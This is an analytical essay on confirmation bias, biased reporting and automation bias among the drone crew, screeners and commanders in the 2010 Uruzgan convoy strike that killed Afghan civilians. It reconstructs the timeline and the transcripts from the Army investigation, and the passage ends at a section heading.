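# Confirmation bias in drone crews' pre-strike observation and the 2010 Uruzgan convoy strike

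## Who watches before a strike, and what confirmation bias is

On 21 February 2010 two US Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles on a mountain track in southern Afghanistan, near the border between Uruzgan and Daikundi provinces. A crew in Nevada had watched the vehicles for more than three and a half hours through the cameras of a Predator, an armed drone they flew by satellite link. The American captain who ordered the strike thought the passengers were Taliban fighters manoeuvring against his team in the village of Khod, but they were all civilians. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

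Uruzgan became a standard case largely because it was so well documented, although several other air strikes in Afghanistan killed more civilians. Major General Timothy McHale led an AR 15-6 investigation, an Army administrative fact-finding inquiry, and its file contains some 2,000 pages of interviews, maps and logs. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the crew's radio and cockpit conversations. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, calls the documents the only public record of a military drone crew's activities during a live operation.

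The transcript includes what the drone crew said among themselves, but only the radio calls of the people they were talking to, and most of the text messages are missing. The file also has no interview with two of the three crew members. Most of the evidence of bias in what people said at the time comes from one room in Nevada, partly because the recording was made there.

### Who could talk to whom

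In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory uses the Army file to reconstruct the links between the people involved. The ground force commander at Khod was a Special Forces captain with authority to order the strike. He had a 12-member American team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers, there to search the village for a bomb factory. His team could pick up insurgent radio talk, which an interpreter translated for him. These intercepts (ICOM in the records) were his main source of information apart from the aircraft. An Air Force sergeant beside him, the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), spoke to the aircraft by radio.

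Neither man could see the drone's video, because the team had left its portable receiver behind. The commander told investigators that the receiver was impractical on a mission that moved by all-terrain vehicle, and that analysts were already watching the video on a ten-foot screen. Going without it also cut the two men off from the military's text chat. The drone crew did not know any of this. Half an hour before the strike, the pilot was still wondering whether the JTAC was with people who could see the video.

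The Predator crew worked at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilot did nearly all the talking to the JTAC, while the sensor operator, in the next seat, aimed the cameras. A mission intelligence coordinator, who sat outside the control station, handled the text chat. At Hurlburt Field in Florida, a team of image analysts known as screeners watched the same video and typed what they saw into the chat. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale was surprised to learn that their lead analyst was a civilian contractor. It also reported that the captain ordered the strike partly on the basis of her analysis, which he would have received second-hand.

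The captain reported to the Special Forces battalion headquarters at Kandahar, which reported to a headquarters at Bagram, north of Kabul.

| Who | Saw the drone's video? | Direct links |
|---|---|---|
| Predator crew, Nevada | Yes, with the best picture | Radio to the JTAC; text chat with the screeners and Kandahar |
| Screeners, Florida | Yes | Text chat with the Predator crew and Kandahar |
| JTAC, Khod | No | Radio to the Predator pilot, a gunship and the helicopters |
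| Ground force commander, Khod | No | Face to face with the JTAC; radio and satellite phone to Kandahar |
| Kandahar command post | Yes | Text chat with the Predator crew and screeners; telephone to Bagram |
| Bagram command post | Yes | Telephone to Kandahar |
| Helicopter crews | No | Radio to the JTAC |

The screeners could not speak to the JTAC or hear what the pilot told him, so a screener who typed that she saw a child could not know whether that reached Khod. The captain could send reports up to Kandahar, but staff there had difficulty calling him back. The officer in Kandahar who arranged air support assumed that the team had switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach the captain, staff in Kandahar had to type a message to the Predator crew, the pilot had to read it over the radio to the JTAC, and the captain then had to turn on his satellite phone.

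So nearly everything the captain knew about the people in the vehicles was what others told him, and most of it came from the pilot. A commander in that position "has to trust what he is being told", one senior officer said to the investigators. Even the battalion headquarters at Kandahar, which had the video, tended to rely more on the text chat than on its own "scratchy picture", its commander told Gregory. The camera system could follow a truck or detect a person standing apart from a group, but by the published image-quality rating that Geographical Imaginations cites, it could not show whether that person was a man or a woman.

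### What the rules required

Before a strike, US forces needed positive identification, or PID. Under the rules of engagement, this meant "reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target", a conclusion about status that could draw on any kind of evidence. Holder points out that the people on the radio that night mostly used the abbreviation for spotting weapons, as in "cannot PID weapons at this time". This was a narrower test, and because rifles were common in rural Afghanistan, a man could carry one without being a lawful target. McHale concluded that identifying weapons was "neither required nor sufficient" for PID.

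The captain's legal ground for firing was self-defence. He relied on hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent use of force against US forces or others they were there to protect, because nobody in the vehicles had committed a hostile act by attacking his team. A commander who found hostile intent could act on his own authority. To order an attack on a named insurgent leader, the captain would also have needed clearance from the air operations centre in Qatar.

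Much then depended on how "imminent" was defined. In 2005 the Bush administration amended the definition in the US rules to include the sentence "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Holder contrasts this with the older doctrine, which goes back to a dispute over a British attack on the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 and allows a state to strike first only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Most European states likewise treat self-defence as a response to an immediate, ongoing attack.

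The American wording sets no limit in minutes or kilometres. The captain later estimated that the vehicles would have taken 15 to 20 minutes to reach Khod, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours. Under a rule this loose, an observer who already thinks a vehicle is hostile can judge it an imminent threat at a distance where a neutral observer would not.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded both US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, had separately ordered restraint, however. His July 2009 tactical directive on civilian casualties was the third from a commander there in just over two years. In the unclassified version, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, he told commanders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" air strikes and similar force against residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt. He permitted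 weapons fired from the air only under narrow conditions, which stayed classified. Commanders kept the right to fire in self-defence when they had no other option. McChrystal reasoned that a force that won its firefights but turned the population against it would lose the war.

McChrystal also pressed his officers, often in person, to show what he called tactical patience. Over the following twelve months, civilian casualties attributed to US and allied forces fell by 28 per cent, but other things about the war also changed in that time, so it is unclear how much of the fall, if any, was due to the directive.

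The Air Force regarded drone crews' ability to watch a target for a long time as a strength. In 2009, the colonel whose wing flew the Predators from Creech said that long observation let his crews make sure they had the right target: "Time is not our enemy. We own time." That is true if each extra hour gives the crew a fair chance of finding out that they are wrong.

### Confirmation bias and its neighbours

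Confirmation bias is the best-known reason why it might not. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, describes it as looking for or interpreting evidence in a way that is "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". A person can do both alone. When people pass evidence along a chain, as they did over Khod, the same partiality can affect what they report, and it makes sense to count that as a form of the bias too.

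Biased search means looking mainly where evidence for an existing belief is likely to be found. *Confirmation bias*, a reference entry on behavioural economics, gives the example of a shopper who already likes a brand and looks for reviews that favour it. On a drone mission, the sensor operator decides where the camera points, and everyone else who depends on the video can search only what the camera shows.

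In biased interpretation, people read the evidence they already have to fit what they believe. Bullard (2020) gives the example of people with low self-esteem, who may misread social cues and come to think even less of themselves. Anyone watching the Predator's video could make this kind of error. For much of the mission it was black-and-white heat imagery, so viewers had to fill in a lot of detail themselves.

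Biased reporting happens when someone passes on evidence that fits their view and omits or softens evidence that doesn't. For example, a man who really wants a flat tells his partner about the light but forgets to mention the damp. She may weigh what he tells her fairly and still choose badly, because his account was already biased. Likewise, however open-minded the ground force commander was, he could weigh only what the pilot and the JTAC told him.

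Observers can reasonably let expectations guide how they read an image. If the intercepts showed that fighters were gathering nearby, a long thin object in a man's hands was more likely to be a rifle than it would have been in a peaceful district. Observers go wrong when they count something as evidence for a belief even though it would have been just as likely if the belief were false. The officer in charge of the screeners made this point about the guns, saying that in Afghanistan there would be weapons "in any large group of men". A few rifles among two dozen men were therefore weak evidence that they were insurgents rather than travellers. A still clearer sign of bias is when an observer takes a rifle as proof of hostility and the lack of one as proof of concealment, because then nothing the camera shows can count against the belief.

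People can also show the bias without wanting a particular outcome. *Confirmation bias* links it partly to unmotivated habits of thought, such as relying too heavily on what one learned first. This makes it harder to judge the Predator crew, because eagerness to fire and an honest early mistake can lead to the same words on a transcript.

Holder's explanation overlaps with confirmation bias but places more emphasis on what the crew and the JTAC were trying to achieve. On this account, they had settled on a strike and were working to make it lawful, which gave them a reason to look for weapons, for "military-aged males" (the US label for men, and sometimes boys, seen from the air) and for movement they could describe as tactical. They gave little consideration to who the passengers really were. Holder does not suggest that anyone knew the passengers were civilians, and concedes that a single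 incident cannot show how common such behaviour is. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since training people to doubt their first impressions would do little about a procedure that rewards them for checking off the conditions for an attack.

Automation bias is a separate error. It means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and it can mislead a person who had no prior belief about the target. Hindsight bias affects whoever judges the case afterwards, because an outcome looks more foreseeable once it is known. One member of McHale's team, quoted in Geographical Imaginations, admitted to watching "this movie from the end back".

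These errors cause harm at two steps, the nomination and the last look. A nomination is a proposal, by a person or by software, to attack a particular person or object. The last look is the final check for civilians or a mistaken target before anyone releases a weapon. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat and a human who reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and stops the mistake. They add that a human reviewer may still fail to intervene, and that automation bias is one possible cause.

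At Uruzgan, people nominated the target. Before dawn the crew of an AC-130 gunship, the other aircraft supporting the team, reported three vehicles north of Khod, and the JTAC replied almost at once that they were "bad". He had the intercepts, but nothing that tied them to these vehicles. When the gunship's crew asked for a better camera, he sent the Predator to see whether its crew could identify any weapons. This was a narrower task than finding out who was in the vehicles, and the Predator crew began it after hearing the JTAC's judgment.

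## The Uruzgan convoy, from first sighting to aftermath

Three Chinook helicopters took off from Firebase Tinsley at 0245 and landed the captain's force above Khod, 20 km to the north, about ten minutes later. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, Gregory explains why the men aboard expected trouble. Their base was named for an American captain who had died six months earlier after a roadside bomb exploded beside his vehicle on a mission to Khod. In November another team had fought the Taliban there for two days. The captain's own team had fired or been fired on 22 times during its previous tour in the area, and on one mission insurgents had wounded five of his men as they left the helicopters. The JTAC was on his last mission before going home and told investigators that his anxiety was high.

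They then had to wait more than three hours in the dark. The helicopters that brought the captain flew only at night, but headquarters had approved only a daylight search, so he could not begin before 0615. Through night-vision goggles, his soldiers watched people climb over walls and duck into irrigation ditches. The soldiers' radios picked up calls for fighters to gather.

Much of this danger was real. When the team searched the village, it found explosives, 1,000 machine-gun rounds and 100 sacks of a fertiliser that the Taliban used in bombs. The people on the radio also talked as if they were planning an attack, telling each other to wait until the aircraft had gone. The captain tested this by having the AC-130 gunship's crew pretend to leave, and an insurgent promptly ordered radio silence to prepare for a possible attack. No attack came, and at 0440 another speaker told the fighters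 to hide their weapons until morning. But the team could not tell from its own radios where any of the speakers were, or whether anyone was answering the calls for help.

### The first judgment, 0445 to 0534

From high ground south of the village, the captain's deputy saw headlights flashing in the north, apparently in answer to lights in the south, and these seemed to give the missing location. At 0445, nine minutes before the gunship reported finding a vehicle, the captain told Kandahar that insurgents were moving in two groups, one to the north and one to the south, to surround his force.

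At 0454 the gunship's crew found three vehicles in the north, five or six kilometres from the nearest US or Afghan troops. One soon dropped out of view. The infrared camera showed what the gunship's commander later called "trucks full of hot spots". The JTAC called the vehicles "bad" before he had collected the evidence for it, and added that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The gunship's commander said there seemed to be "unlawful personnel" in the back, without giving a reason. By 0503 the JTAC was "pretty sure" that the rules allowed a strike, because of hostile intent and "tactical maneuvering", which means moving to gain an advantage over an enemy. All he knew about the vehicles' movement was that they were heading roughly towards Khod.

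The captain then asked the gunship to fire ahead of the vehicles to contain them. Its commander hesitated because his sensors could not show whether women or children were aboard, so he wanted the Predator's camera. The Predator pilot had one vehicle in view at 0509 and reported "definite tactical movement". At 0512, when the Predator crew had been watching for about three minutes, the JTAC radioed, "Need to destroy all these vehicles and all the people associated with them".

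The gunship commander's caution did not last. He was running out of fuel, and at 0514 he told the JTAC "we're all set up, up here" and asked what he wanted done. The JTAC took this to mean that the gunship's crew thought they had enough grounds to fire. The commander later testified that the vehicles were too far from the team to be an obvious direct threat, but Geographical Imaginations finds no sign in the transcript that he was reluctant to fire. The captain, however, held back. Nobody had clearly seen weapons and the vehicles were still a long way off, so at 0522 the JTAC conceded that "the current rules of engagement don't fit". The gunship left at 0534, and the Predator pilot told his crew, "All right, so it's us."

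Some of the passengers had got out at a compound, and at about 0526 they climbed back into the vehicles just as a Taliban commander on the radio was telling his men to move to the bazaar in Khod. The coincidence impressed everyone. The captain later said that for every insurgent transmission "there was an equal ground reaction" by the vehicles. This was probably his best evidence, but it was weaker than it felt. Insurgents talked all night about gathering and moving, while the vehicles kept stopping, starting and turning on a bad road, so some messages would have matched the vehicles' movements whoever was inside. To learn anything from the matches, someone would also have had to count the messages that matched no movement.

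### The people in the vehicles

The passengers came from a group of poor villages in Daikundi. Some of the men hoped to find work in Iran. The passengers also included students returning to university, shopkeepers and mechanics going to buy stock and parts, and families with medical appointments or relatives to visit. Most were Hazaras, a mainly Shia people whom the Taliban had massacred several times between 1998 and 2001.

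They travelled together for safety. Their route followed dirt tracks through Taliban country to Highway 1, the national ring road, where insurgents and criminal gangs ran checkpoints and charged tolls. Setting out in the dark presumably left them more daylight for the highway. Nasim, a mechanic, said afterwards that they had been a little afraid of the Taliban but not of government forces: "Why would they attack us?"

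Their precautions looked military from the air. When one man stood apart from the others at a stop, the Predator pilot took him for "one of their important guys", and the sensor operator thought he had a security detail. Some of the men may well have been keeping watch, since they too were worried about the Taliban. A sergeant on the captain's team who later saw the video thought the men might have been urinating.

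The Afghan forces at Khod, whose local knowledge the Americans valued, also misread the convoy. According to the captain's deputy, they said that nobody came down from there at night with their lights on, "announcing their presence", and that the vehicles must be bringing reinforcements. But fighters who know that American aircraft are overhead would have reason to keep their headlights off. The deputy recalled a growing feeling through the night that "they were coming for us".

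### How a precaution became an emergency

With the gunship gone, the captain wanted other aircraft, because the Predator had only one missile left, not enough for the vehicles it was following. Its crew had reported a possible rifle and, on very little evidence, the possible use of human shields. The captain then telephoned Kandahar at about 0540 and asked for an "AirTIC".

TIC stands for "troops in contact", meaning soldiers exchanging fire with the enemy. Declaring one brought aircraft within eight to ten minutes on average. Special Forces also used the term "AirTIC", which was not in official doctrine, to request aircraft nearby in case a fight began. Geographical Imaginations uses the logs to show that this distinction was lost before the request reached the helicopter crews. The request went from Kandahar to an air support centre in Kabul, then to the regional command, and then to an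 Army aviation brigade, where it arrived as a plain "TIC". Nobody along the way had the job of checking it. One Air Force general later wrote that those who provide air support do not decide whether a TIC "is 'real' or not".

The crews of two Kiowa scout helicopters had reported for duty near Tarin Kowt, Uruzgan's capital, at 0600, expecting a routine patrol. Instead they learned that a team they knew well was in a fight. They "got freaked", one pilot said, and they were in the air by about 0630. Another pilot believed that the team was "about to get rolled". Soon after take-off their lieutenant radioed that they were responding to "2-3 technical trucks with heavy weapons, 35-50 Taliban maneuvering on their positions". A technical is a pickup with a mounted gun, but nobody had seen a heavy weapon on any of the convoy's vehicles. The only report of heavy weapons that night came more than an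 hour before the vehicles appeared and concerned fighters supposedly coming from the south.

The reported numbers had also grown. At 0536 the log at Kandahar recorded a report from the captain that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". The screeners had just called one possible weapon. People passed on the alarming part of a message and dropped the qualification, which they could do without lying or even being keen on a strike. The helicopter crews took off with a more frightening picture than anyone watching the video had, though one crewman said he later learned that the fighting had not started.

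### The turn west and the fear of encirclement

A third vehicle joined the other two at 0602. At 0627, after the passengers had stopped for dawn prayers six or seven kilometres from the captain's nearest men, the JTAC explained that the captain meant to let the vehicles come close before attacking. The helicopters were to wait to the south, out of earshot. This plan would at least have tested the captain's belief, because vehicles going somewhere else would never have arrived.

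Shortly before 0655, two F-15E fighter jets flew over noisily. Staff in Kandahar had tentatively promised slower attack planes, and the captain, who had asked for helicopters, telephoned to complain. The vehicles, which had been driving south, now turned west along a ridge. The JTAC reported that insurgents on the radio had started talking about stopping movement, and the captain believed the jets had alerted them. The jets may have frightened the drivers, but the passengers were taking a roundabout route to the highway anyway.

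At 0708 the JTAC told the Predator pilot that the vehicles were either trying to flank the team or continuing west "to avoid contact". People who were avoiding contact posed no imminent threat. The screeners thought the vehicles were leaving, but the Predator crew never passed that assessment on to Khod.

Meanwhile, reports from the ground made the captain more afraid of being surrounded. At 0607 he had received a report that the insurgents had enough men to fight and that his force would not be able to leave. At 0744 the JTAC described a call for all fighters to gather. He said two groups were talking to each other and suspected that one was in the vehicles. Soldiers at the outer checkpoints saw women and children leaving their villages for open ground, which the captain took as a sign of an impending attack. Much further south, Afghan guards were already exchanging fire with insurgents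 who had heavy machine guns. The JTAC also worried that bad weather could keep the Chinooks away for two days. The team's other way out was to the south.

At 0806 the JTAC told the pilot that "special intelligence" showed the northern group trying to link up with another force coming up from a village in the south. Geographical Imaginations could not trace this intelligence. It did not come through the Predator crew, and there is no sign of a message from Kandahar.

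Together these reports gave the captain good reason to expect an attack on Khod, but very little reason to think that the people in the vehicles would take part in it. The villagers would have fled and the machine guns would have fired even if the mountain road had been empty. The link to the vehicles rested on the JTAC's suspicion, the apparent match between radio talk and movement, and intelligence about a "northern group" that somebody still had to identify as the convoy. Yet the captain became convinced that the vehicles were circling round "to close off the envelopment", and so took their turn away from Khod as part of the encirclement he had first reported at 0445.

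The captain may have had a second motive. Early on, he and the JTAC had suspected that a senior Taliban commander was in the convoy. The captain said he gave up this idea, but the JTAC told McHale that the captain still believed it. An account of the strike quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015) supports the JTAC's version, saying that the captain took the convoy's turn away from Khod as confirmation that a senior commander was aboard. Attacking for that reason would have been legally awkward, because he had no clearance to target such a commander. McHale accepted that the captain acted mainly because he believed his men were in imminent danger.

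### The attack

The captain said he radioed Kandahar between 0820 and 0830 to report that he was about to clear the helicopters to fire. Investigators could not confirm this, because the surviving record of his reports before the strike stops at 0650. Officers at Kandahar were by then arranging, without his knowledge, for different helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

The Kiowas had refuelled and were waiting on the ground at Firebase Tinsley when the JTAC called them forward. According to Dead Wild Roses, their crews learned only that there were at least three weapons and 21 "military-aged males", and that the helicopters were clear to engage. The JTAC had heard more from the Predator pilot, who at 0738 gave him the same count of men along with "no females, and two possible children", in the exchange reproduced in Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011).

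The captain cleared the attack at 0843, and at about 0846 a Hellfire missile hit the leading vehicle. Several Americans watching the video thought at first the vehicle had driven over a Taliban bomb. The helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the pickup and both SUVs, but the Predator did not fire.

By then the vehicles were at least twice as far from Khod as when the gunship found them. The distances in Geographical Imaginations come from different people and are all rough, but they only increase after the dawn prayer.

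| Time | Distance from the force at Khod | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0454 | 5 to 6 km | Gregory, for the gunship's first sighting |
| About 0520 | 7.8 km | Gunship commander |
| 0617 | 6 to 7 km | Gregory, for the stop to pray |
| About 0720 | 11 km | Predator pilot |
| Soon after 0800 | 12.8 km | A sergeant at Kandahar, measuring on a map |
| 0846 | 15 km | A member of McHale's team |

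The last two figures may both be right, since the vehicles were moving again by the time of the strike. An older post by Gregory puts them 12 km away when the missile hit. Newspapers mostly gave seven miles (about 11 km). Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* gives that as the distance when the drone first spotted the vehicles, so its readers would not have learned that the convoy had spent much of the morning moving further away.

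### Recognising the victims

The helicopters stopped firing when a crew saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The Predator crew took longer to recognise that women might be present. At 0853, seven minutes after the first missile, the safety observer (a senior pilot who had joined them shortly before the strike) asked whether the people on the screen were wearing burqas. The sensor operator said it looked like it. The pilot replied that they had all been identified as males, with "no females in the group". The sensor operator then described someone who seemed to be wearing jewellery "like a girl, but he ain't".

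The sensor operator was a replacement who had been at the controls for less than half an hour, because the usual operator had begun a scheduled break at 0830. The replacement first saw burqas but, when reminded of the earlier count, talked themselves out of seeing a woman. This is one of the clearest moments of biased interpretation in the transcript, because nobody still needed to justify firing. It also shows that a new observer is of limited use if a colleague tells them the answer.

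The helicopter pilots then reported there might be women at the scene, and at 0910 the mission intelligence coordinator said he could see women and children. The screeners confirmed it.

The captain's team reached the site by helicopter about three and a half hours after the strike. He testified that the scene was "horrific". His medics treated the survivors, and military helicopters flew 12 injured people to American and Dutch hospitals at Tarin Kowt. Soldiers searched the wreckage for weapons and found none. Somebody, probably from a nearby village, had already lined up the bodies and covered them. A Navy bomb-disposal expert with the team was convinced that the site had been "tampered with". This left open the possibility that someone had taken away any weapons, so the failure to find them did not have to count in the victims' favour.

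Command posts had to report likely civilian casualties immediately, but the Los Angeles Times reported that two of them, one run by Special Forces and the other by conventional forces, waited about 12 hours. Headquarters in Kabul learned of the civilian casualties only in the early evening. Geographical Imaginations says that investigators found evidence that staff refused to accept the first reports, and describes a strong suspicion that someone altered early briefing slides to hide the casualties.

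McChrystal spoke to President Hamid Karzai that evening and expressed his regret. ISAF Joint Command's first public statement, *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (2010), followed on 22 February. It still described the target as "suspected insurgents" and said the ground force had found women and children after arriving at the scene. That was true, but people watching from the air had recognised the women and children hours earlier.

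### Counting the dead

The US Army paid families $5,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. It made 23 payments for deaths, which matches the official figure of up to 23 killed. If it also paid for all 12 of the injured, it paid $151,000 in total.

Other counts of the dead differ. In an older post on Geographical Imaginations, Gregory, also working from the Army's file, gives 15 or 16, but in his later essay he writes that the number is still unclear. Press reports the day after the strike gave 27, including four women and a child, down from an initial 33. The payments show how many deaths the Army compensated, which may differ from the number of people killed because the Army may have accepted some claims it could not check.

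The number of passengers is just as uncertain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan said there were more than 30, while press reports said 42. Early reports mentioned three women and three children who escaped unhurt. With the 12 injured, that makes 18 survivors, so the vehicles carried 34 people if 16 died and 41 if 23 died. At 0738, after more than two hours of watching the video, the screeners counted 23 people, well below even the lowest of these totals, and no women.

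## How the crew and the screeners read weapons, children, prayer and direction

The screeners missed so many of the passengers partly because of where the camera pointed. Early in the pursuit, the sensor operator decided to keep it on the pickup unless someone told him otherwise. The lead screener testified, as quoted on Geographical Imaginations, that most of the time she could see only the pickup and part of the second vehicle. The operator zoomed out when the vehicles stopped, but she still could not see the passengers unless they got out. The pickup carried only men, most of them in the open back, while the women and children rode in the two SUVs. So for hours everyone watching the video saw mainly men, though nobody had chosen the pickup for that reason.

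### What the picture could show

The operator would have lost detail by keeping all three vehicles in view. The Predator was circling at about 14,000 feet, and Cockburn writes in *Kill Chain* that the operator lost what detail he had if he zoomed out even slightly. The safety observer compared the view to looking through a soda straw.

For most of the night the camera used infrared, which records heat. It shows people as light or dark shapes without faces and doesn't show the colour of their clothes. Colour mattered because bright clothing made the helicopter crew stop firing. After sunrise the sensor operator could use a colour camera, but he often went back to infrared. Cockburn adds that both kinds of camera work less well at dawn, when the passengers got out to pray.

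The video also lost quality because the military compressed it to fit the available bandwidth and sent it over several networks. Creech had the best version. The lead screener said hers "isn't that great", and at other posts the picture sometimes froze. Gregory, on Geographical Imaginations, cites an estimate that even at full magnification this kind of infrared video came close to 20/200 vision, the American threshold for legal blindness.

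At about 0530 the officer in charge in Florida doubled the staff in every position on his team. Normally, according to Cockburn, one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions, two screeners passed these on to Nevada, and another analyst handled the maps. The extra people might catch something a colleague had missed, but they were all watching the same narrow video feed.

The crew could see the vehicles far better than the people, and talked about them at length. Over some three hours they took the SUVs for a Toyota, a Chevrolet Suburban, a Chevrolet Tahoe, a Suzuki, a jeep and a Ford Explorer. Gregory thinks they kept returning to the subject because they were more familiar with American cars than with Afghans. Whenever somebody noticed a grille or a door that didn't fit, the crew dropped the last guess and tried another. The make of the vehicles didn't matter, but the changing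 guesses show that the crew could revise an opinion about a blurred shape on a screen, which they rarely did about the passengers.

### Weapons

At about 0515 the pilot asked whether an object near one of the men was a rifle. The sensor operator said it might just be a warm spot where the man had been sitting, and that he had only ever been able to recognise a rifle when somebody moved it around, slung it over a shoulder or fired it. The pilot replied that he "was hoping we could make a rifle out."

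At this stage the pilot was still careful on the radio. The JTAC had asked the crew to look for mortars, and the sensor operator called "possible mortars" over the intercom, but the pilot told the JTAC only that people were "definitely carrying objects" he could not identify. Within about a minute the JTAC was telling the other aircraft about "cylindrical objects in their hands". A redacted passage may explain the change in description. Travellers would have been carrying things too, and Cockburn mentions that the women had brought turkeys as presents for relatives in Kabul.

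At 0529 the sensor operator noticed that the men seemed to have a cold patch on their chests. The pilot said that people had lately been wrapping their weapons in their clothes "so you can't PID it". The sensor operator backed him up by describing a strike a couple of weeks earlier, a story told in a note on Geographical Imaginations. In that account, observers had watched a group for hours without seeing anyone sling a rifle, but photographs of the bodies showed all sorts of equipment. If accurate, the story gave the crew some reason to think that fighters hid their weapons, but no reason to think that these men were fighters, because a shawl on a February night would presumably look cold too.

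A few minutes later a man seemed to sling something over his shoulder as he got into the pickup. The pilot and the sensor operator thought it was a rifle. The screeners, reviewing the same moment, typed that he had a "possible weapon". The pilot passed this to the JTAC and the gunship as a possible rifle. The JTAC answered that the rules of engagement meant they had to be careful. "Sounds like they need more than possible," the sensor operator told his colleagues.

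The crew got more reports of weapons at the prayer stop. At 0624 the pilot relayed a report from the screeners that a man near one of the SUVs appeared to be holding a weapon. Two minutes later the mission intelligence coordinator read out a report of another weapon on the ground, which somebody might have picked up. According to transcript extracts published by the anti-war campaigner David Swanson, the sensor operator replied, "I didn't quite catch that but I believe it." He had also decided that a hot spot in the back of the pickup was "all their guns".

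By now the pilot thought that the screeners in Florida were confirming what his crew in Nevada saw. He said that when he made a radio call and then looked at the text chat, the screeners "will have said the same thing". But McHale's report found that the screeners had made only one weapon call without prompting from the crew. If a colleague has just told an analyst that a man has a rifle, she knows where to look and what to look for, so her agreement is weaker evidence than a separate sighting. The crew had the better picture and would often have noticed things first even if nobody was biased. Still, the captain at Khod had what seemed to be two sources in agreement, and no way of knowing that the screeners had mostly been responding to the crew.

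The screeners did filter out many possible weapons. The pilot told McHale's team that there were "probably 200 instances" of long cylindrical objects, then put the number of weapons at about 30, and finally conceded that the screeners had definitely identified only one or perhaps two. McHale's report counted three identified weapons in more than three and a half hours. Gregory notes that this may have been one weapon identified three times, and the lead screener remembered seeing at most two at once. If nobody removed weapons from the wreckage, the screeners' few identifications were also wrong.

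The crew suggested reasons why they could not see weapons. When the passengers got out again during a long stop for repairs that began at about 0725, the sensor operator supposed that they had "mostly left their weapons in the vehicles". The JTAC said he was looking for something bigger than an AK-47, such as a mortar. The pilot promised to keep looking but said "we haven't seen it yet". A few minutes later the crew discussed whether the passengers might be sitting on the tubes of a dismantled mortar in one of the SUVs.

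### Children

At 0536 the screeners typed that there was at least one child near an SUV, and a minute later that the child was helping the men load it. The sensor operator swore, asked where, and demanded a still image. He didn't think Afghans would "have kids out at this hour". The pilot read that the child was helping a "military-aged male" and said, "that means he's guilty". He then asked why the screeners hadn't written "possible child", and why they were so quick to identify children but not a rifle.

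Some of the crew's doubt about children was reasonable, since a child on that video was a small shape among larger ones, and the sensor operator said he had seen nobody who looked that short. But a few minutes earlier the crew had welcomed a possible rifle, a much smaller object, without demanding a still image. They asked for more proof of a child than of a rifle, and this is better evidence of bias than their language is.

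At 0538 the screeners reported two children at the red SUV and none at the pickup. In one message, the pilot told the JTAC about a "possible rifle" in the pickup and "two possible children in the SUV". The screeners had used "possible" for the weapon, but the pilot apparently added it for the children himself. He later told McHale that if the screeners called something and the crew were not sure, he would report it as a possible. Holder says that the pilot had no authority to change a screener's call.

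The screeners' original wording is slightly uncertain. Their messages are missing from the radio transcript, and an intelligence sergeant from Bagram read them to the investigators from a printout. He later said that "it was all possible before the engagement", but Geographical Imaginations notes that none of the child reports he read out contained the word "possible". According to the Los Angeles Times, the Army's Special Operations Command suggested that a civilian contractor working as a screener might avoid definite calls for fear of liability. On children, at least, the lead screener's team seems to have been more definite than the crew wanted.

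The pilot passed the report on within two minutes, so the JTAC knew early that there might be children in the vehicles. But the crew did not try very hard to find out. At 0540 the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. The mission intelligence coordinator asked whether that was the child getting in now. "I'll stay with the pickup truck," the sensor operator replied. This was consistent with his earlier decision, and the pickup had the possible rifle in it. But he could have moved the camera, and he had just been complaining that he could not see any children.

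By 0551 the pilot had changed his mind. He told the others that the reports of children and human shields were "both pretty accurate now", and asked what the rules of engagement said about that. The sensor operator answered that the ground commander was assessing proportionality and distinction, the legal duties not to cause excessive civilian harm and not to attack civilians deliberately. He also thought that if the people in the vehicles opened fire first, any civilian casualties would be the enemy's responsibility. So the crew could accept that children were aboard without becoming less sure about the men.

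At about 0620, the mission intelligence coordinator passed on the screeners' call of an "adolescent" near an SUV. "Teenagers can fight," the sensor operator said. The coordinator added that anyone who picked up a weapon was a combatant.

The most important exchange came during the repair stop. At 0735 the pilot told the JTAC that they had seen "approximately two children". Three minutes later he relayed the screeners' full count, which again described the two as "possible". The JTAC asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about twelve, without consulting the screeners, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The screeners then agreed on "adolescents" and soon reduced the number to one. Holder points out that nothing on the ground changed in those two minutes. As with most of the weapons, the screeners gave their answer after hearing the crew's.

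The JTAC replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, though nobody had reported seeing an armed child. The JTAC and the captain later told McHale that age meant something different in Afghanistan. The captain said the Afghan forces he worked with included fighters as young as 12, and the JTAC would count a boy of 13 as a "military-aged male". The Taliban did recruit boys, so a young teenager in the vehicles would not have shown that the men were civilians.

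The JTAC had asked the right question, because a toddler would have been much harder to explain. According to Cockburn, four of the passengers were under six, and two boys aged three and four died. At 0915, half an hour after the strike, the sensor operator looked at a child on the screen and said it seemed "younger than an adolescent to me". The safety observer said there was "no way to tell". That answer would also have been better at 0738, when the crew gave the JTAC an age they had guessed from a blurred shape.

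### Prayer, lookouts and a supposed scuffle

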